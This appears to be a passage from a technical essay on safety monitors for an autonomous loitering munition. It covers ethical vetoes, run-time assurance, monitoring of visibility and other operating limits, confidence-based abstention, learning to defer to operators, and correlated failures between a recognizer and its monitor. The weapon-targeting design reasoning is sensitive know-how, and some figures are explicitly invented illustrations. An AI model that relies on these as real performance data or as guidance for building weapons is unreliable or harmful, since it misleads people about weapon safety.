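In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), Jason Scholz, an Australian defence scientist, and Jai Galliott, an ethicist, proposed a less ambitious "minimally just" weapon. It leaves the choice of target to people and blocks only attacks that are clearly forbidden. For example, it might call off an attack if it recognizes a red cross on a vehicle or a person who is surrendering.

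A veto doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, because it can only remove attacks. Adding one to an existing missile can't make the missile choose a new target. Suppose 10,000 attacks include ten on marked medical vehicles. A detector that recognizes nine of the ten and wrongly refuses 1% of the other attacks will make about 109 refusals. About 100 of those would be mistaken, but the veto would save nine medical vehicles and still allow 99% of the other attacks.

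An enemy could illegally paint red crosses on its tanks to trigger the veto. Many people whom the law protects, including most civilians, carry no symbol. Commanders who trust the veto may also launch attacks they would otherwise have considered too risky, so the total number of wrong attacks might not fall. Scholz and Galliott's case is strongest if commanders keep choosing targets as carefully as before.

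The minimally just weapon attacks unless it recognizes something protected, so poor visibility tends to make it more permissive. If haze reduces the detector's success from nine medical vehicles in ten to three, the weapon will attack the other seven without any sign that the detector has stopped working properly. Arkin's governor holds fire by default, so poor visibility should make it more restrictive, provided that the recognizer's reported certainty falls as the image gets worse.

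A designer could avoid relying on that certainty by adding a prohibition to the governor's list, such as "do not fire when visibility is below 3 km". The munition would then need a way to measure visibility that doesn't depend on its recognizer.

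## How does a monitor detect an exceeded limit and change the weapon's mode?

To act on a visibility reading, the munition needs a written limit to compare it with, a rule for combining it with other readings, and a safe action to take when visibility falls too low. Aviation engineers have published an approach to this called run-time assurance, in which simple, well-tested software checks a more complicated system while it operates and takes over if necessary. No manufacturer seems to have published such a design for a weapon with a learned recognizer, so applying it to the notional munition involves some guesswork.

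### Simple software that overrules a complicated system

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began immediately. If that path comes too close to the terrain on a stored map, the system takes control, and it returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

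In that case the unreliable part was a person, but it can also be software. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, engineers run two controllers, a high-performance one that they can't fully verify and a simpler one that they can. If the first is about to put the system in an unsafe state, a switch gives control to the second. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, reports that one of the architecture's inventors described this as using "simplicity to control complexity". *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main controller is complex, but a secondary one uses the control laws of the older 747 to keep the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

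ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) makes the idea an industry standard for uncrewed aircraft. One benefit is that engineers can update the complicated software without certifying everything again. A munition would benefit less, because retraining its recognizer could change the conditions in which the recognizer works, and engineers would then have to revise the limits too.

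Auto GCAS can detect dangerous flying from an aircraft's height, speed and direction, whatever the cause. A munition's monitor can't detect a wrong target this way, because the munition flies the same way whether it is diving at a tractor or a tank. The monitor can only check whether the recognizer has proved reliable in similar conditions, which is weaker evidence.

### From a written limit to a change of mode

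Engineers start by listing the conditions in which the system performs acceptably. In the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) warn that too little detail can hide a danger. Designers may overlook that some laser scanners can't detect glass doors if an office robot's list mentions only "doors", or overlook the differences between children and adults if a shuttle bus's list mentions only "people". The munition's "temperate terrain" could have the same problem if it covers both summer wheat and bare winter mud. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) builds the list by working back from possible accidents to the conditions that could cause them. This seems safer than listing whatever the existing sensors measure.

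Each limit then needs a measurement, which may be indirect. In one of the York examples, a car with a rainfall limit treats the limit as reached when its automatic wipers switch to their rapid setting. The wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit, which leaves a safety margin.

The readings can be wrong, so ASTM requires an "input manager" to check them before the monitor uses them. For example, it should reject a compass heading outside the range of 0 to 360 degrees. This check would have missed the error in the Iranian unit that shot down Flight PS752, because its heading was wrong by 105 degrees but still within that range. ASTM also requires a consistency check, which could compare the compass with satellite readings taken as the vehicle moves.

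The designer also has to decide how the monitor treats a missing reading. Auto GCAS doesn't start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, which makes sense because there is normally a conscious pilot. If a munition followed the same rule, a broken visibility sensor would let it keep attacking in haze. A munition should probably treat a missing reading as an exceeded limit.

The simplest rule is to block attacks if any reading is outside its limit. This rule can still allow attacks in combinations of conditions that nobody tested. Suppose engineers tested the recognizer in dim light with clear air, and in thin haze at noon. Dim light with thin haze would satisfy both limits, although nobody tested them together. Three conditions with four levels each make 64 combinations to test. A more careful rule would allow attacks only in combinations that the engineers tested, or that lie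 between tested ones.

A mode manager then chooses what the munition does. ASTM requires that exactly one function be in control at any time, and that a priority scheme choose between fallbacks, such as by picking the one with the lowest risk. The designer should also list the mode changes the software allows. The munition might go from searching to holding fire, and from there to returning or disarming, but it should have no way to rearm itself. Hawkins and colleagues list some changes that should never happen, including a switch from human control to autonomous operation while the system is outside its limits. For example, if haze has made a munition revert to having an operator designate its targets, it must not start choosing its own when the radio link drops.

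Finally, the fallback has to work wherever the munition might need it. ASTM defines the coverage of the whole system as

(M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …),

where each M is the set of conditions in which one monitor works and each F is the set in which one fallback works. In other words, at least one of each must work. If the only fallback is to fly home by satellite navigation, haze is covered, but haze with jamming is not. ASTM's rule is to use the system only within its coverage, which is hard to follow when an enemy controls the jamming.

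A simple fallback is easier to verify. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has only one manoeuvre, and a German experimental cargo drone ends its flight if it crosses a set boundary, to keep it away from populated areas. Finding empty ground for a munition to come down on is more complicated. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. A munition could similarly calculate a route to empty ground at regular intervals, check it, and keep the last one that passed. If a later calculation failed, the munition would still have a usable route, at least until it ran short of fuel.

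### Which limits can a sensor measure?

A munition can measure some conditions with an instrument but must infer others from the camera's images. The checks below are examples for the notional munition.

| Condition | Possible check | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hours running, sensor temperature | Counter, thermometer | Measured |
| Navigation error | Compare satellite and inertial positions | Measured |
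| Daylight | Light sensor | Measured |
| Visibility above 3 km | Instrument that detects light scattered by haze | Measured, but only near the munition |
| Temperate terrain | Position on a land-cover map | Measured indirectly |
| Unfamiliar ground, such as fresh snow | Compare images with those used in training | Inferred |
| New camouflage | Look for unusual activity inside the recognizer | Inferred |
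| Civilians among the targets | Second model trained to detect people | Inferred |

Even the measured conditions can be misleading. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) points out that a vehicle's sensors record different values at different times and places. The air around the munition may be clear while haze covers the target 1,500 m away.

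In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) set up both kinds of check for a model that finds runways in images taken during landing. A rule-based monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with a stated approach path. The stated conditions also included clear daylight and no fog, but the monitor couldn't check these because the data contained no weather information. The researchers then added fog, blur, noise and changes in brightness to the test images. These changes didn't affect the recorded position or attitude, so the rule-based monitor couldn't detect them.

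To catch such changes, they added a monitor that measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It flagged an image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images. On the munition, this might detect haze without a visibility instrument, because haze blurs edges. But it could miss a tank under a new camouflage net in bright sun, because an image of the tank could have ordinary values for all four.

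Inferred checks also produce false alarms in ordinary conditions. If each of the four properties is extreme in 1% of normal images, and they vary independently, the monitor will flag 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, of normal images.

A third monitor checked values inside the model for signs of an error. Monitors of this type, some of which use the model's confidence scores, might detect the camouflage, but they may also make the same mistakes as the model. Rule-based monitors are easier to verify, so it makes sense to use them for whatever an instrument can measure and to use inference for the rest.

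### Margins, persistence and re-entry

Suppose the munition allows attacks only when visibility is above 3 km. In patchy haze, successive one-second readings of 3.1, 2.9, 3.2 and 2.8 km would change its mode three times. It might start a dive, pull up and start again, using fuel each time. ASTM calls this rapid switching "chattering", and Hawkins and colleagues call it "flip-flopping".

ASTM has the monitor act at a trigger threshold inside the real limit. This margin helps allow for sensor error and gives the fallback time to work. In a York example, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h treats 12 km/h as its limit. Similarly, the munition might stop attacking at 3.5 km instead of 3 km.

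A persistence time reduces false alarms from stray readings. Suppose the munition takes one reading a second and 1% of readings are wrongly low. A monitor acting on single readings would raise about 18 false alarms in half an hour. If it waits for three low readings in a row, the chance of a false alarm falls to about one in a million for any three readings, or one false alarm in roughly 560 half-hour searches. This assumes that the errors are independent, but a smear on the sensor would make all three readings wrong.

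The munition also needs a stricter rule for returning to attack mode than for leaving it. For example, it might resume attacks only after visibility has stayed above 4 km for a minute. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "latched" if it stays in its fallback mode until it meets a separate condition like this one, and "unlatched" if it returns to normal as soon as it is back inside the limit. Some latched systems wait for a person to reset them, which would suit a munition that had come down and disarmed itself.

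Waiting can be dangerous too. In March 2018 one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Smart Cities Dive, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing her label between vehicle, pedestrian and "other". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that with each change, the software treated her as a new object and lost track of her earlier path. It recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A one-second delay, which Uber's engineers had added to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, then left only 0.2 seconds before impact.

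Uber's delay was a persistence time that stayed the same however little time was left. A munition could wait for several readings while it searches, when a delay does little harm, and for fewer once it starts to dive.

### Is there enough time to stop?

Being inside a limit doesn't mean there is still time to act. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed but can't avoid crashing. For a weapon, the condition is

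time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time left to the point of no return.

Suppose the notional munition dives at 100 metres a second from 1,500 m away, so it will hit its target in 15 seconds. Under the earlier assumptions about how sharply it can turn and how far its blast reaches, it must start turning at least 1.4 seconds before impact to spare the target. That leaves 13.6 seconds for everything that must happen before the turn. The times given below for deciding and acting are invented.

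| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Detect: three low readings, one a second | Up to 3.0 |
| Decide: choose the new mode | 0.5 |
| Act: start the turn | 0.5 |
| Total before the point of no return | Up to 4.0 |
| Turn far enough to spare the object | 1.4 |
| Total before impact | Up to 5.4 |

The munition can therefore respond in time to haze that appears during the first 960 m of the dive, but perhaps not during the last 540 m. Taking ten readings a second would cut the detection time to 0.3 seconds and the total response time to 2.7 seconds, so the munition could respond until it was 270 m away. But three readings taken within 0.3 seconds are more likely to share the same error, so the persistence time would give less protection against false alarms. This time budget also leaves no time to consult an operator.

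How much warning a margin gives depends on how fast conditions change. If visibility falls by 200 m a minute, stopping at 3.5 km gives two and a half minutes' warning before visibility reaches 3 km. If the munition flies into a fog bank and visibility falls by 400 m a second, the same margin gives only 1.25 seconds, and the munition needs four. Four seconds' warning would require a threshold of 4.6 km, and the munition would then hold fire on many days when its recognizer works well.

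Most of the checking is better done before the dive, when the munition can still easily keep circling. It could start a dive only if every reading had been within limits for the past minute. Checks during the dive would then only have to catch sudden changes.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

A monitor checks only the conditions its designers listed. The Uber car's designers left out an ordinary one. Fortune (2019) quotes the accident investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A precise sensor and a generous margin don't help if the software has no rule that uses them. The Patriot at Dhahran likewise had no rule limiting its running hours.

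People often make up for gaps like these. Osborne and Hawkins point out in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that designers of traditional systems trust a person to react safely to the unexpected. Designers of autonomous systems can't always do that, so they need more confidence that they have identified the dangerous situations in advance. A pilot who sees snow for the first time may become cautious without a rule about snow, but the notional munition would not.

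Checks for unfamiliar images can catch some of these omissions, since fresh snow probably looks unlike anything in the training set. They are less likely to help when the change is invisible, such as when the enemy starts parking military trucks beside ambulances.

Engineers can also add to the list after the system enters service. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the situations that designers wrote down with recordings from real operations. The recordings are fairly easy to get from a car that returns to its depot every night. A munition destroys its recordings when it attacks, so it would have to transmit them first, and jamming could prevent that.

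## Can a learned target recognizer tell when to abstain?

A recognizer usually outputs a confidence score with each answer, so a designer could also make the munition hold fire whenever that score is low, even if the cause is a condition nobody listed. Machine learning researchers call this selective prediction and have worked on it since the 1950s. It can be very effective on images like those engineers used to set it up. A weapon would need it most in new conditions, but the evidence there is much less encouraging.

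### When is abstaining cheaper?

The basic rule compares two costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose a wrong attack costs ten units and a forgone attack costs one. If the recognizer has a probability p of being right about an object, attacking costs 10 × (1 − p) on average, while holding fire costs 1. Attacking is the cheaper choice only if

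10 × (1 − p) < 1, or p > 90%.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the general form. If a mistake costs 1 and abstaining costs c, the classifier should answer only when p exceeds 1 − c. Here c is 0.1. The munition doesn't need the exact value of p, because 92% and 99% lead to the same decision. (Strictly, holding fire costs something only if the object really was a target. Allowing for that moves the threshold to 10/11, or about 91%. How to choose the costs is a question for a later section.)

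Chow's rule is optimal if the designer knows p, but a learned recognizer only estimates p from examples. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that the rule isn't appropriate when the confidence scores are inexact. An error of a few percentage points can reverse the decision when p is near the threshold, but not when p is far from it.

### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system as a classifier plus a second function that either lets its answer through or replaces it with "don't know". Two numbers measure its performance:

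coverage = answers given ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ answers given

If the notional munition held fire on all 100 opportunities outside its limits, it would avoid 20 wrong attacks but lose 80 sound ones. A confidence threshold could do better if the wrong picks tend to have the lowest scores. The table shows how many attacks would be wrong if the munition attacked only the highest-scoring objects. The figures for the useful ranking are invented.

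| Attacks allowed | Wrong, perfect ranking | Wrong, useful ranking | Wrong, useless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| 50 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Engineers plot selective risk against coverage to get a risk-coverage curve. With the useful ranking, the risk falls from 20% at full coverage to 6% at half coverage, but with the useless ranking it stays at 20% however often the munition abstains.

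The ranking also determines whether a threshold is worth having. Under the ten-to-one weighting above, allowing 50 attacks with the useful ranking gives a penalty of 3 × 10 for the mistakes plus 50 for the forgone attacks, or 80 units, compared with 100 for never attacking. With the useless ranking, no threshold beats never attacking, so the crude monitor would be the better design.

A common remedy for unreliable scores is to recalibrate them, for example by converting every 95% to 85% if the recognizer has proved overconfident. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that this does little for the curve, because most recalibration leaves the objects ranked in the same order. In the paper's tests on photographs, averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking most. Recalibration still matters for Chow's rule, which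 requires that objects scored at 90% be identified correctly 90% of the time.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Engineers can choose the confidence threshold so that it comes with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, an early example for modern neural networks, needs labelled images that were not used in training. It sorts them by confidence, tries a threshold, and counts the mistakes among the images above it. It then calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few mistakes. If that rate is below the user's limit, the method tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one.

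For example, if the recognizer makes five mistakes in 1,000 answers, its observed error rate is 0.5%, but its true error rate could be as high as about 1.05% at 95% confidence. Trying ten thresholds gives ten chances for an error rate to look low by luck, so the method uses a stricter calculation, which raises the bound to about 1.4%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and birds. Their network labelled 93.5% of the images correctly when it could not abstain. When it could abstain and the error rate had to stay below 1%, with 99.9% confidence, it labelled 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a limit of 5%, it labelled 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong.

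Newer methods mostly use conformal prediction, which gives guarantees for any model by comparing new cases with held-out ones. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends it to harm scored on a scale from 0 to 1. For each new case, the method calculates a number E from the held-out cases so that E multiplied by the unknown harm averages at most 1. If a system acts only when E is at least 1/α, then αE is at least 1 whenever it acts, so the average harm per case, counting abstentions as zero, can't exceed α.

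This guarantee limits the total harm but not how often the system is wrong when it acts. With α at 1% and 1,000 opportunities, it allows ten wrong attacks on average. A munition that attacked only 20 times and was wrong in ten would satisfy it. Bai and Jin therefore offer another guarantee, which limits the average harm per case acted on, and a commander would probably want both.

Neither guarantee ensures that the system is useful, since a munition that never attacks satisfies any limit on wrong attacks. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this with one certificate that covers the error rate, how often the system makes a prediction, and whether the value of those predictions outweighs the loss from abstaining.

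### Why the guarantee stops at the limits

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume that both come independently from the same source. Conformal methods usually need a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out and new cases is equally likely. Choosing which cases to answer can break this condition, because the chosen cases no longer resemble the whole held-out set. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) restores exchangeability by applying the same selection rule to the held-out and new cases.

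No such repair is available when a munition leaves its validated conditions. If the engineers took all the held-out images in clear daylight, the guarantee doesn't apply to images taken in haze, because they come from a different source. The munition would still use the same threshold, and its output wouldn't show that the guarantee no longer applied.

Suppose the recognizer gives an object in haze a confidence of 95%, but only 70% of objects with that score in haze are really targets. Using the losses above, the munition calculates an expected loss of 10 × 0.05, or half a unit, for attacking. The loss for holding fire is one unit, so it attacks. The true expected loss for attacking is 10 × 0.30, or three units. Engineers could correct the score if they had enough labelled images from haze. But with those images they could also have tested the recognizer in haze and might have added haze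 to the validated conditions.

Recognizers can give unfamiliar images high scores because the scores for the possible labels usually add up to 100%. A high score therefore means that one label fits much better than the others, but that label may still fit poorly. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. An image may be ambiguous, such as a distant outline that could be a tank or a tractor, or it may be novel, meaning that the training set had few or no images like it. An ambiguous image tends to split the score between labels, while a novel one may still get a high score for a single label.

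Some methods can adjust for a change in the mix of images. Bai and Jin extend theirs to covariate shift, in which some kinds of image become more common but any given image still has the same chance of showing a target. Suppose 100 of 5,000 held-out images, or 2%, show haze, and engineers expect haze in 40% of images in service. They could raise each hazy image's share of the total weight 20-fold, but the guarantee would then depend heavily on those 100 images. Weighting can't help if none of the held-out images show haze. The engineers also have to know how common haze will be, which they can't if it arrives unexpectedly. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) still calls covariate shift an underexplored problem for selective classification.

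*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can give a guarantee under every possible change in conditions unless it makes assumptions about the change or declines to answer in some cases. The theory allows a system to abstain on individual cases or to reject the new conditions altogether. Rejecting the conditions is close to what an engagement inhibition does.

Experiments confirm that abstention gets worse as conditions change. Rabanser and Papernot tested models on increasingly corrupted photographs, and a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. As the changes grew, the models' rankings got further from perfect, and more of their confident answers were wrong. The researchers recommend pairing selective prediction with a more robust ranking or a separate check for changed conditions.

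A separate check might not help a recognizer choose which images to answer. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), a study of fetal ultrasound, models trained to identify the scanner were better at detecting changes in image quality but worse at deciding when another model, which identified the body part in view, should abstain. An image can be unusual in ways that don't affect the answer. A munition might use one function to detect haze and another to rank the objects seen through it.

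### Radar and infrared tests

Little published work tests abstention on military targets in new conditions, but recent radar research shows how badly recognition can fail. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to identify 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images taken over sandstone and bare soil. The network identified 96.8% of the vehicles in new images from those scenes but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes, where random guessing would identify 2.5%. A model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8%.

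The background explains part of the drop. Shaya trained another version of the network on images with the vehicle blanked out. This version identified the vehicle correctly 75.6% of the time in the training scenes, presumably because particular vehicles had stood on particular ground, but only 6.9% of the time in new scenes. Blanking out the background instead of the vehicle raised accuracy in new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%. An older collection of images of ten military vehicles has the same weakness. A network reached 73.3% accuracy on it using only a narrow strip of ground around the edge of each image. It scored 99.1% on the whole images, so a designer who saw only that score would have no reason to suspect the problem.

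Missing training examples caused another kind of failure. A vehicle's appearance on radar depends on how steeply the radar points down at it. Shaya trained networks on images of all 40 vehicle types from one angle, but only 30 of them from a second angle, 45 degrees from the first. At the second angle, the networks correctly identified 9.0% of images of the ten missing types and mislabeled 89.5% as one of the other 30. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when none of the 40 types had training images at the second angle. The networks seem to have learned to associate that angle with the 30 types. They identified 68.6% of the images of those 30 types correctly, so they would have seemed fairly competent to a user.

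Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but the experiments counted labels and didn't report confidence scores. A confidence threshold might have stopped some of the errors. As a simpler safeguard, Shaya proposes comparing the radar's angle with the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The radar already records its angle, so this check doesn't depend on the network's confidence. On the munition, the check would work like a rule-based monitor, except that each type of target would have its own limits.

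In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested a confidence gate on a drone detector they built, which combines an infrared camera with an ordinary one. The gate lets the detector report a drone only if its estimated uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below a threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and four ways of combining the cameras. In three of the four, the uncertainty never rose above 0.046 on frames where the detector would otherwise have reported a drone, so the gate never blocked a report. In the fourth, the gate blocked some reports, but this didn't improve the results.

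A better gate could have caught some of the detector's mistakes. Some of its outlines missed the drone by a wide margin, and in the three variants where the gate never fired, the uncertainty estimate was only modestly better than chance at identifying these errors. The confidence scores were least accurate in the hardest thermal crossover sequences, in which a drone and its background are at similar temperatures. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was at least 14 percentage points there, compared with about 6 across the whole test. These sequences came from the same collection of videos, though, so they did not test the detector in new conditions. The drone was also in view in about 99% of the infrared frames, which gave the detector little opportunity to learn when to assign low confidence.

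Infrared detectors can fail almost completely on unfamiliar images. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) scored how well one detector's outlines overlapped the real targets, with 1 being a perfect match. The detector scored 0.29 to 0.61 on three widely used datasets, but 0.001 on images of tiny ships taken from space. That test didn't include abstention either. There seems to be no public measurement of selective risk for the recognizer of any fielded weapon, inside or outside its validated conditions.

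### Rare objects

A threshold may work badly for uncommon objects even when the overall error rate is low. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five collections of photographs, X-rays and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Models tend to rely on a misleading clue in each collection. In one, most waterbirds are pictured against water and most landbirds against land, so a model may do badly on a waterbird standing in a wood. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy in all five collections, but it helped the worst group less than the others and sometimes lowered that group's accuracy.

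In a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. A confidence threshold removes the least confident answers first, so it keeps the confident errors that a model can make when it relies on the background, such as misidentifying a waterbird in a forest.

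In an invented example, the notional munition's recognizer meets 950 common objects and 50 of a rare type, such as a tracked harvester.

| Objects | Wrong answers, no threshold | Wrong answers, with threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 38 of 950 (4%) | 4 of 700 (0.6%) |
| Rare | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| All | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) | 16 of 720 (2.2%) |

The threshold reduces the overall error rate from 5.8% to 2.2%, but raises the rate for harvesters, the rare type, from 40% to 60%. The number of wrong answers about harvesters still falls, from 20 to 12, so their drivers are safer as long as commanders don't use the munition more freely than before. But a unit that moved to a region where half the objects were harvesters could not rely on the 2.2% average, because about one in five answers there would be wrong.

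A statistical guarantee can hide the same problem. According to *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the overall error rate can stay within a limit while a minority group exceeds it, and the usual method cannot detect this. Engineers could demand a separate guarantee for each type of object, but they would need enough examples of each. If they have only 20 images of the harvester and the recognizer gets them all right, its true error rate on harvesters could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take about 300 images without a mistake.

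Jones and colleagues had more success with models trained from the start to have similar accuracy across groups. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group. But this training requires designers to identify the groups beforehand, and they may not know which rare vehicles a weapon will encounter.

### Learning to defer

Shaya's rule passes difficult images to an analyst regardless of whether the analyst would do any better. Learning to defer takes this into account by training the classifier together with a rule for passing cases to a particular person. Madras and colleagues introduced the idea in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), and in 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published a training method that many later systems build on.

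Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, explain how that method works. Each training example needs an image, the correct label and the label that the person gave. The network has one output for each label and an extra output for "defer". Training adjusts the network to make

−log s(correct label) − log s(defer)

as small as possible, where s is an output's share of the total score. The second term counts only when the person was right. The "defer" output therefore rises on the kinds of image that the person handles well. In service, the system defers if that output is the highest, which ideally happens when

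P(person is right) ≥ P(most likely label is right).

When a munition can defer to an operator, the operator's chance of being right replaces the fixed penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule. The munition defers if the recognizer has a 75% chance of being right about an object and the operator has an 85% chance, but not if the figures are 97% and 95%.

The standard method assumes that either the model or the person will answer. If the recognizer has a 60% chance of being right and the operator 65%, it defers to the operator, although at ten-to-one costs neither is good enough to justify an attack. A weapon would need a third option of holding fire. (How operators respond to the cases they receive, and whether they have time to, is a question for a later section.)

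Standard learning to defer also assumes that the person's skill stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their version of the method tracks such changes using the time of day or the person's recent record. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a simulated person whose accuracy followed that of a real volunteer who did much worse late in the session. Standard learning to defer was 90.4% accurate, and the version with a memory of past answers was 93.7% accurate. The new version also did better on chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over the week.

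These experiments change the person but keep the task the same. Haze changes both, because the operator of a munition usually sees the same degraded picture as the recognizer. Suppose that, for small and distant objects in clear air, the operator is right 95% of the time and the recognizer 80%, so the system learns to defer to the operator on such objects. In haze, the operator's accuracy might fall to 60% and the recognizer's only to 70%. The system would keep deferring to the operator, though the operator is now less accurate than the recognizer. Both would also be well below the required 90%.

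A system could in principle correct itself by learning from results. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a method that keeps learning while people's skills and availability change. In one simulation, two experts gradually swapped specialities, and the system changed which cases it sent to each. Mou and colleagues found that feedback on the person's answers added at most 0.36 percentage points when the person's accuracy changed as it had in training, but helped more when that accuracy dropped unexpectedly. Their system gets this feedback only for cases it defers, and only if somebody later checks the answer, and there would be few such checks with a loitering munition.

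## Do the recognizer and its monitor miss the same things?

Haze may impair the operator, the recognizer and the monitor at the same time. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when two components fail together because they share a cause or a weakness, as the Cruise taxi's driving software and fallback did. A munition's monitor is most useful if it works when the recognizer is wrong, but its overall detection rate doesn't show whether it does.

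### Two wrong attacks or eight

Suppose the notional munition has a monitor that detects 90 of the 100 opportunities outside the limits and misses ten. The recognizer picks a wrong object in 20 of the 100. A wrong attack goes ahead only if both fail, so it is tempting to multiply 20% by 10% and expect two wrong attacks. But the correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(recognizer is wrong) × P(monitor misses, given that the recognizer is wrong).

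The last term equals the monitor's overall miss rate only if the two failures are independent, meaning the monitor is equally likely to miss whether the recognizer is right or wrong. That may not be true. A monitor that checks the recognizer's own images for blurred edges might miss a thin haze that leaves outlines sharp but hides the details that distinguish a tractor from a tank. Most of its misses would then be cases the recognizer also gets wrong.

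| Out of 100 opportunities outside the limits | Misses fall at random | Misses cluster on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Detected by the monitor | 90 | 90 |
| Missed, right object attacked | 8 | 2 |
| Missed, wrong object attacked | 2 | 8 |

A test that counts only how often the monitor detects an exceeded limit would give 90% in both columns. The monitor is useful even in the worse column, where it reduces wrong attacks from 20 to eight, but a commander who relied on the multiplication would expect only two.

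The outcome could also be better than under independence. If all ten of the monitor's misses fell on cases that the recognizer got right, no wrong attack would go ahead.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

Software engineers faced this problem long before learned recognizers existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The calculated gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

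Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

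The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one test in 1,000. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Similar teaching at one university can't explain the shared faults, because they appeared at both universities. Some came from the same mathematical misunderstanding. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always at limited precision. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as the others.

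These were short programs that all solved the same problem, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. A second program was still useful in their experiment. Their counts imply that an average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while an average pair failed together about 13 times, so the second program worked in about 98% of the cases where the first one failed. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), later work by Les Hatton also found that several versions can be worth having even if they don't fail independently.

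### Why separate work isn't enough

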